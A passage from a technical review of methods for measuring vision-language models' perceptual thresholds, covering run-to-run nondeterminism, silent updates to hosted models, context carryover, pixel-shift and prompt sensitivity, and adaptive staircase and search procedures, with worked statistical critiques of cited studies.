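| InternVL3.5-38B | 17.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% |

The study defines these figures as the share of comparisons that differed across the three runs. But it also gives a maximum and a standard deviation for each, which suggests that they are averages over the three pairs of runs. If so, the share of comparisons that changed at least once is 1.5 times the reported figure, or 27% for InternVL's contrast judgments and 3% for Claude's.

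These rates give a rough value for ρ. If a model chooses each position about half the time, ρ is one minus twice the rate of disagreement between two runs, so a rate of 5% corresponds to the 0.9 in the example above. The value of ρ for contrast is about 0.96 for Claude and 0.64 for InternVL. Three repeats of a pair are equivalent to 1.03 independent trials for Claude and 1.3 for InternVL, so new pairs are a better use of the calls even for the least consistent model.

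As with people, the changes tended to occur where the two pictures differed only subtly. Repeating trials near a threshold should therefore be more informative than these averages suggest.

Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, since a model that always chose the first picture would never change its answer. Claude's contrast judgments changed the least, but its ranking of the seven processing methods had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human ranking. GPT-5.2 changed its overall-quality judgments six times as often as Claude, yet its correlation was 0.86. Both correlations are imprecise because they cover only seven methods.

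### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy.

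A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. Near-ties are probably most common around a model's threshold, where adaptive trials cluster.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test a similar change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. A long chain of reasoning has hundreds of chances to diverge this way, compared with only a few for a one-word answer.

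Results on a simple visual task can vary little between repeated runs. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models classify the same 625 photographs 31 times at temperature zero. Three open models, including Qwen3-VL, gave the same results every time. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 74.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points. If that interval is for the average, a single run typically differed from the average by about half a point, or three photographs. The standard error from using 625 photographs is 1.7 points, so the choice of photographs affected measured accuracy more than repeating the run did.

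Model outputs vary more on harder judgments. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used VLMs to classify 43 home videos of young children. Five identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero gave accuracies up to 7 points apart, a difference of three videos. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they ran eight versions of the screening procedure repeatedly, and between 16% and 37% of videos changed label at least once. Those runs used different output seeds, so the requests were not strictly identical. The researchers attribute the variation to the provider's servers, and note that reasoning models may also sample their hidden reasoning at random even at temperature zero.

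Even at temperature zero, a bisection search on a hosted model may find different breaking points for the same image on different runs. Running a small share of the images two or three times shows how much of the error comes from this variation.

### Models that change between test dates

A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update the weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address, and cites a fault that misrouted up to 16% of requests. A threshold measured during such a fault would mix results from two systems.

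In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted text models every hour for over four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over many requests. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to guarantee stability.

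Because the method can detect a single extra training step, many of these changes may not have noticeably affected answers. It also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

Some changes do affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. When they asked the same version twice, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

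None of these studies measured a visual threshold, but they give enough reason to report the date when one was measured. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a published evaluation may not describe the model customers now receive. An experimenter comparing two hosted models can alternate between them instead of testing one this month and the other next month. Repeating a fixed set of images at the start and end of the experiment also helps detect changes in a model, provided the experimenter knows how often answers to those images change within a single day.

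### Trials that share a context

A model's context is everything it processes when it produces an answer, including earlier questions, images and replies in the same conversation. If several trials share a context, earlier trials can influence later ones.

Kisel and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they put ten photographs into each request. With randomly mixed photographs, GPT-4o classified 75.8% correctly and Qwen3-VL 63.5%. When all ten belonged to the same class, the scores rose to 86.0% and 77.0%, because the models often gave the whole group one label. Corrected labels reduced these gains to about 4 and 7 points. If a perturbation test put several blurred copies of one picture into a request, the answer to the sharpest copy could carry over to the others in the same way and make the threshold too high.

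Models can also carry answers over to trials with nothing to see. *Benchmark of Subtyping Pathological Stimulus Persistence and Confabulation in Multimodal AI*, a conference abstract, describes a test of Gemini Live models with the "tumbling E" from eye charts, which points in one of four directions. After some ordinary trials, the models received blank trials, with the camera either on but showing no letter or turned off. They kept reporting directions, often for more than 20 blank trials in a row.

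This is weak evidence about how common the problem is, since the abstract gives no sample sizes or persistence rates. It also does not mention a control in which models received blank trials without earlier letters. Asadi and colleagues found that VLMs readily answer questions about missing images, so some of these reports might have occurred without the earlier trials. The abstract suggests that the models may fail to clear "visual buffers", but a model that copied its previous answers would behave the same way.

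Wan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness*, studied a related effect in video. In one DIQ-H test format, a model answers questions about frames with motion blur, sensor noise or compression, followed by clean frames in the same conversation. The recovery rate, which is the share of error cases in which the model's final answer is correct, ranged from 38.9% for Phi-3-Vision to 78.5% for one configuration of GPT-4o. Another GPT-4o configuration reached 54.0%.

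A model that fails to recover might also get the question wrong when it starts with a clean frame, so the failure doesn't prove that the earlier damage caused the final error. Asking about that frame in a new conversation would test this. The ranking of models is also uncertain, because the benchmark adjusts the damage according to each model's earlier errors, so the models may not have faced equal damage.

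A robot that works from continuous video might need two thresholds, one for the level of damage at which it starts to fail as the picture gets worse and one for the level at which it recovers as the picture improves. If errors persist, the second threshold will be at a milder level of damage. A staircase run in one conversation would mix the two thresholds because it repeatedly raises and lowers the damage.

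Starting a new conversation for every trial prevents earlier images and answers from influencing later ones through the context. But a repeated image still isn't new evidence, and five questions about one photograph may all fail because the same object has become unreadable. Images with the same noise pattern also remain related, as do trials run before and after a provider's update. These cases still require the wider intervals developed for non-stationary human observers.

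### Shifts of a few pixels

A model can change its answer when an undamaged image is shifted slightly. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images left and right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, wrapping the strip pushed off one edge around to the other. They switched off random sampling. The open models answered 7,600 questions from NaturalBench, a set of simple but deceptive questions about photographs, and the two hosted models answered the first 560.

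| Model | Answers changed by a shift | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer under at least one of the eight shifts for 17% of images. If each shift had an independent 6% chance of changing any answer, that figure would be 39%, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of fragile images. For one of these images, a two-pixel shift changed the model's answer to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" from "yes" to "no", and the answer flipped back and forth at other offsets. These flips were not just the result of a near-tie, because the probability of "yes" swung widely instead of staying near 50%.

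The researchers also had another language model rephrase each question in ten ways. About a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed at least once, though some of the rephrasings may have slightly altered the question's meaning.

These results make a single image's breaking point hard to interpret. If a search finds that an image fails at blur step 7, a copy shifted by four pixels might fail at step 5. A mild perturbation that changes 5% of answers may also do no more harm than shifting the image would. Shifted but undamaged copies would make a good control.

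Randomly shifting an image can also make a deterministic model's answers vary between trials, which shows how stable its answer to that image is. But repeated shifts add little to the effective sample size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was about 79%, and 6% of its answers changed, so the correlation ρ between trials on the same image is about 0.8. Showing 20 images at five positions each would then give about as much information as 23 independent trials. Shifts may change more answers near the threshold, which would make them more useful there.

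### Longer prompts

Wording can affect contrast thresholds, and it also affects how much image damage it takes to change an answer. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL models short questions and then the same questions surrounded by polite filler, such as a request to read carefully. They used 500 images each from GQA (photographs) and CLEVR (computer-generated shapes), with 78 perturbed versions of each image.

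The experiment measured how far each perturbation moved the log-probability of the correct answer. On the 8B model, the longer wording cut the variance of those movements by 70% on GQA and 81% on CLEVR. On the 2B model, it cut the variance by 24% on GQA and 35% on CLEVR.

Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, as the researchers acknowledge. With short questions, the 8B model typically gave the exact text of the correct answer a probability below 0.2%, but it could still score well because the test compares only the listed options. The longer wording raised that probability to between 6% and 94%, depending on the question type, and a probability already close to 100% has little room to rise. The rate at which damage changed the chosen option, a fairer measure, fell in 12 of 16 comparisons, by 24% on average.

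The accuracy figures show what this means for a threshold:

| Model and test | Short, clean | Short, damaged | Long, clean | Long, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 83.9% | 81.6% | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CLEVR | 95.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GQA | 73.4% | 71.6% | 84.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CLEVR | 78.9% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 94.7% |

The longer wording mostly raised scores on undamaged and damaged images alike. It reduced the loss from damage by a point or less in three rows and increased it in the last. If passing requires a score of 80%, the 2B model fails both tests on undamaged images with short questions but passes both on damaged images with long ones. If failure means a ten-point drop, the average damage is too mild to cause one with either wording. Elsewhere the study reports a largest gain of 5.8 points on damaged images, which conflicts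 with the last two rows unless those comparisons were scored differently.

By contrast, after adjusting for length, harder questions that combined more objects, attributes and relations made the model's probabilities more sensitive to damage in all four combinations of model and test. A threshold measured with "Is there a cup?" may therefore overstate the model's robustness on "What colour is the cup to the left of the chair?"

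An experimenter can treat prompt wording as another source of random variation by measuring the threshold with several prompts. If five reasonable wordings give thresholds of 36, 38, 41, 44 and 46, their average is 41 and their standard deviation is about 4. A sixth wording should then be expected to give a threshold that differs from 41 by 4 or 5 units, even if each of the five measurements is accurate to within one unit.

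## Adaptive searches for a model's failure point

No published study appears to have used a staircase, QUEST, psi or QUEST+ to measure a VLM's tolerance to noise, blur or occlusion. The closest studies vary letter size with a staircase, step through severity levels until a model's answer changes, or search for a small change that makes a model fail.

### Staircases on simpler networks

Adaptive tests of artificial vision are older than VLMs. *PsyPhy* (2016), a framework for testing image-recognition models with methods from psychology, lets the experimenter choose perturbation strengths adaptively or fix them in advance. The tests are the same as those used on people, except for an added step to choose the undamaged images.

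*Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021) used a staircase to measure a neural network's threshold. The network, which was trained for the task, viewed Landolt rings (circles with a gap on one side) through simulated optical blur and reported where the gap was. The gap shrank after a correct answer and grew after an error. The last gap size after 30 trials gave the threshold. The fitted curve had a fixed slope, a guess rate of one eighth and a lapse rate of 2%, so the program had to estimate only the threshold.

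This design holds the blur constant and varies the size of the detail to find the smallest detail the network can read at that blur strength. The same test, repeated at several blur strengths, could work for a VLM, probably with a higher lapse rate.

Newer procedures have not filled the gap. Zhao and colleagues compared QUEST+ and psi-marginal using simulated participants who followed the assumed curve exactly, so the comparison can't show whether a VLM's answers would follow it.

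### Staircases over letter size

Two conference abstracts from the University of Calgary describe staircases run on VLMs. Both use the tumbling E from the blank-trial study in the previous section. The staircase changes the letter's size, and the observer reports which way the letter points.

*Temporal Reliability of Sequential Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Artificial Agents* gave people 3 seconds per answer and models 17 seconds. It scored both on an instability index that covers delays, timeouts, drifting answers and answers that persist from earlier trials. People scored 0.03 and the models 0.23. The abstract does not report a threshold, the number of trials or the names of the models. A slow server can also cause timeouts, so part of the difference may be unrelated to vision.

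*Mitigating Temporal Confabulation and Improving Calibrated Perception in Real-Time Vision–Language Models* reports 40 staircase trials. A model got 20 right on its own and 30 right with added software that rechecked doubtful answers.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in a staircase procedure, because a plain staircase adjusts letter size to keep any observer near 50% correct, however good their eyesight. If the added software had improved the model's reading, a working staircase would have moved to smaller letters and left accuracy about the same. The rise to 75% could instead mean that the second run had more trials with large letters, or that it reached the smallest size available. The letter sizes would show which explanation is right, but they aren't in the abstract.

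*Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions* (Sandhu and Hu, 2026) gives much more detail about people who took the test. The data cover 1,154 trials in 77 sessions. The average letter height fell from 29.4 arcminutes on the first trial to 5.0 on the twentieth, which is about the size of the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart. Sandhu and Hu interpret this decrease as convergence on a threshold.

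The record of steps makes that doubtful. Once a plain staircase reaches the threshold, about half of its steps should make the letter larger, but only 0.6% of all steps did, or about six in 1,077. The letter shrank in 89.2% of steps and stayed the same size in 10.2%. A program that shrank the letter by 9% on every trial, whatever the answer, would also go from 29.4 to 5.0 arcminutes, and its curve would flatten in much the same way. The column recording whether answers were correct was unusable, so the record cannot show whether people could still read the smallest letters.

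The instability scores are also hard to compare. Sandhu and Hu's score for people, 0.034, includes only delays and timeouts, because the other two components require knowing which answers were correct. The models' score, 0.23, seems to include all four components.

### Models that misread large letters

A letter-size staircase assumes that the observer can read large letters. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested this assumption indirectly in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. They uploaded charts to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and did not always record the exact model version. Each chart had 61 tumbling Es in eleven rows of decreasing size. On four charts, every letter pointed the same way.

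In the faster of two modes, Claude and Gemini got every letter wrong on the chart of upward-pointing Es. The models gave every letter on a chart the same label for 96–100% of the single-direction charts, depending on the model. When that label was wrong, it was wrong for the largest letters as well as the smallest.

The table shows how this could affect a staircase that presents the four directions equally often, if a model does as well on single large letters as it did on the charts. The averages for Claude, Grok and Gemini are ranges because the paper gives only a range for the rightward chart.

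| Model, fast mode | Average accuracy over four directions | Staircase aiming for 50% | Staircase aiming for 70.7% | Staircase aiming for 79.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | about 97% | works | works | works |
| Claude | 72–75% | works | barely works | fails |
| Grok | 66–69% | works | fails | fails |
| Gemini | 25–28% | fails | fails | fails |

When a staircase fails, it enlarges the letter until it reaches the largest size, then stays there. An experimenter who reported that size as the acuity limit would be mistaking confusion about direction for poor acuity.

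Even a staircase that settles can underestimate the model's acuity. An observer that reads three directions perfectly but always misses the fourth falls from 75% accuracy on large letters to 25% on illegible ones, so it reaches 50% after losing half of its accuracy above chance. An observer that reads all four directions falls from 100% to 25%, so it reaches 50% only after losing two thirds. The staircase therefore stops at a larger letter for the first observer, even if both resolve detail equally well.

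Other results suggest that the failure depends on which letters are shown together. Claude scored 98.7% on charts that mixed the directions. If a quarter of those letters had pointed upward and Claude had missed them all, it would have scored at most 75%. So unless the mixed charts had very few upward letters, Claude could read upward letters when they were mixed with others, but not when every letter on the chart pointed upward. A staircase shows one letter at a time, and neither result establishes how a model would do in that case.

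Claude's score also depended on how it was accessed. When the prompt included a rule for working out the direction, Claude scored 98.6% through the API and 71.7% in the chat application's fast mode. Without the rule, its API score fell to 50.1%, so a change of prompt could determine whether an acuity staircase works at all.

These charts can't replace a staircase, because a model may read a few letters and repeat the label for the rest, as models did with groups of similar photographs in the previous section. It would be better to start by showing about 20 large single letters in each direction, then run the staircase only on directions that the model can tell apart. Running a separate staircase for each direction would not solve the problem, because a model that answers "right" by default is correct on every rightward letter, however small.

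### Searches that step through severity levels

The JND search by Chen and colleagues comes closest to an adaptive test using blur, noise and masks. It goes through the levels in order and stops after three consecutive reports of a difference, so the answers determine when it stops but not which level it tests next. Finding a JND at level 30 takes 32 comparisons, whereas bisection over 50 levels would take six.

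Searching upward in small steps also creates many opportunities for false reports to end the search early. Suppose a model wrongly reports a difference 20% of the time, independently at each level below its true JND. Over 30 levels, it has a 17% chance of doing so three times in a row. If the same range is divided into 60 levels, the chance rises to 32%. The same model's measured JND therefore depends on how finely the scale is divided.

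How a test handles unusable answers can matter even more. In a pilot test that excluded invalid explanations, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a contrast difference in 75% of comparisons at the mildest levels, up to level 5. In the main search, its average JND for contrast was level 36. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap is more likely this large because the main search counted invalid explanations as "no difference". An adaptive test of a VLM needs a rule for such answers before it starts, because each one can send the search in the wrong direction.

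*Resolution as a First-Class Decision* (2026) measures the smallest size at which each image is still sufficient. Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about the image at ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the original area, and a language model judges whether each answer means the same as the answer at full size. Bisection would need to test at most four of these sizes, but it would usually miss answers that change and then change back.

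#### Choosing a severity that costs 15 points

Researchers sometimes need to impair several models equally rather than measure a threshold. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how far into a model restoring clean image tokens could still repair a damaged image. They compared blur, noise and low light in seven models, so they needed a severity of each that impaired the models to a similar degree.

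For each combination of model, benchmark and type of damage, one study tested severities 5 to 8 on the same 200 questions. It chose the lowest severity that reduced accuracy by at least 15 points. If none did, it used severity 8 and recorded that the drop was smaller than 15 points. This is a small version of the method of constant stimuli, because the model's answers affect which severity is chosen but not which tests are run.

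They then checked each chosen severity on the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Conditions | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 591 | 21 | 21 |
| GQA | 900 | 21 | 17 |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | 15 | 9 |

In total, 47 of the 57 conditions passed. The check is lenient, because a condition passes if

accuracy drop + 1.645 × standard error ≥ 15 points

Suppose blur changes 17% of answers on MMBench from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The drop is 12 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the questions are independent. The left side comes to 15.1, which is above 15, so the condition passes. The rule removes only conditions whose drop is clearly below 15 points, so a smaller drop can pass when its standard error is larger.

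The full check is still useful because 200 questions give a noisy estimate. With a standard error of about 3 points, a severity whose true score drop is 12 points has about a one in six chance of a measured drop of at least 15. Choosing the first severity to pass tends to favour severities whose drop was overestimated by chance.

The chosen severity is only an upper limit on the threshold. If severity 5 already lowers the score by more than 15 points, the threshold could be anywhere below it, since the calibration did not test levels 1 to 4. This matters little for Bhutani and colleagues, who needed comparable damage. Across the types of damage, the depth at which repair stopped working varied by at most 1.44 layers within any one model on MMBench. If they had used the same severity number for every model, differences in the amount of damage could have distorted that comparison.

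### Searches for the worst case

Software testers often want to find any input that makes a system fail. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) presents a program that looks for such inputs for models that locate objects by drawing boxes around them. The program can change the image, the prompt or both.

For images, the program mixes 12 kinds of change, including blur, noise, fog and cutouts, each with its own strength. It tests the model on 50 mixtures, then keeps and alters those that do the most harm for the least visible change. It repeats this for up to 100 further rounds, so one search can test 5,050 versions of a single image. The program measures the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It uses only images that start with an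 overlap of at least a half, and it stops early if the overlap falls below about a quarter while the changes stay within set limits.

On photographs of a single object, changes to the image alone made InternVL3.5-8B lose the object in 78% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-4B in only 5%. Searches tested an average of 258 versions for InternVL and 4,489 for Qwen, so most of the Qwen searches probably ran to the end without finding a failure. The comparison is uneven because InternVL located the object well enough to qualify in only 32 photographs, against 95 for Qwen. When the search could also alter the prompt, Qwen's failure rate rose to 89%.

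The smallest failing change found by such a search differs from a threshold on a psychometric function. The threshold describes how often a model fails on typical images at a given strength, while the search picks out the worst of many attempts. Suppose a model answers correctly for 99.9% of the random noise patterns at some strength. Its psychometric function would show almost perfect accuracy there, but a search through 500 independent patterns would have a 39% chance of finding a failure, and a search through 5,050 would have a 99% chance. The smallest failing change therefore gets smaller as the search gets longer, even though the psychometric function stays the same. An evolutionary search uses the results of earlier attempts, so it may find failures even faster.

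The search also mixes several kinds of damage, so its result can't be placed on a single scale of blur or noise. It stops at the first version that meets its limits, so a milder version may also make the model fail. A company that expects ordinary camera noise needs the psychometric function, while one that expects deliberate attacks needs to know the worst case.

Weissl and colleagues also checked whether people could still do the task, which would be a sensible step in any threshold study. People judged 60–76% of the altered inputs clear enough, depending on which model the inputs were made for. On those inputs, people's boxes had an average overlap of 0.47 to 0.54 with the correct ones, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models' boxes. So most of the failures were not simply due to illegible inputs, though agreement between the human judges was low.

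### What an adaptive test would save

A fixed grid can waste many trials. If a model's contrast threshold is 0.02, about 155 of the 160 contrasts that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested lie above it, most of them far above.

An adaptive test might need far fewer queries than a fixed grid. For example, a grid with eight noise levels and 200 new images at each level takes 1,600 queries, while four interleaved staircases of 40 trials each take 160 in total.

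The saving in queries is smaller when both methods must be equally precise. Model A from the first section has a midpoint of 40. If the grid's eight levels are 10, 20 and so on up to 80, and the guess rate, lapse rate and slope are known, the grid estimates that midpoint with a standard error of about 1. The staircases would have a standard error of about 1.8 if every trial fell exactly at the midpoint, and closer to 2 in practice. They would need 500 to 650 trials to match the grid, so the saving is about threefold. A standard error of 2 may still be good enough if the models' midpoints are 15 units apart.

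The 160 trials also omit checks that a VLM needs. They include few or no clean images and no trials without an image, so they cannot be used to estimate the lapse and guess rates. They provide little information about the slope or about whether accuracy recovers at strengths far above the threshold. They do not test the same image at increasing strengths, and a short test on one day cannot detect a later change in a hosted model.

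For some of these checks, the experimenter could add 100 clean trials, 100 trials without the image and 50 trials at each of three fixed strengths. This would bring the total to 510, still less than a third of the number in the grid. With 50 trials, the standard error is up to 7 points, so the experimenter could notice a large recovery in accuracy but not a small one. The experimenter can also start two staircases at mild noise and two at severe noise. For model A, the two pairs should agree to within about 8 units. A larger gap would suggest that accuracy changes direction as noise increases, or that the staircases were too short to reach the threshold.

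The grid also lets researchers compute a threshold under any of the criteria in the first section, whereas a staircase targets one accuracy level chosen in advance. A program can send all 1,600 grid queries at once, but four staircases need 40 rounds, each of which has to wait for the previous round's answers.

A researcher who has already run a fine grid can test a staircase without querying the model again. A program can simulate the staircase thousands of times, drawing a recorded answer at random from each level it visits. Comparing the resulting thresholds with the one from the full grid would show how often a 160-trial staircase gets that model's threshold wrong. The three severity levels in a typical benchmark are too few for this, but eight or more closely spaced levels around the threshold could be enough.
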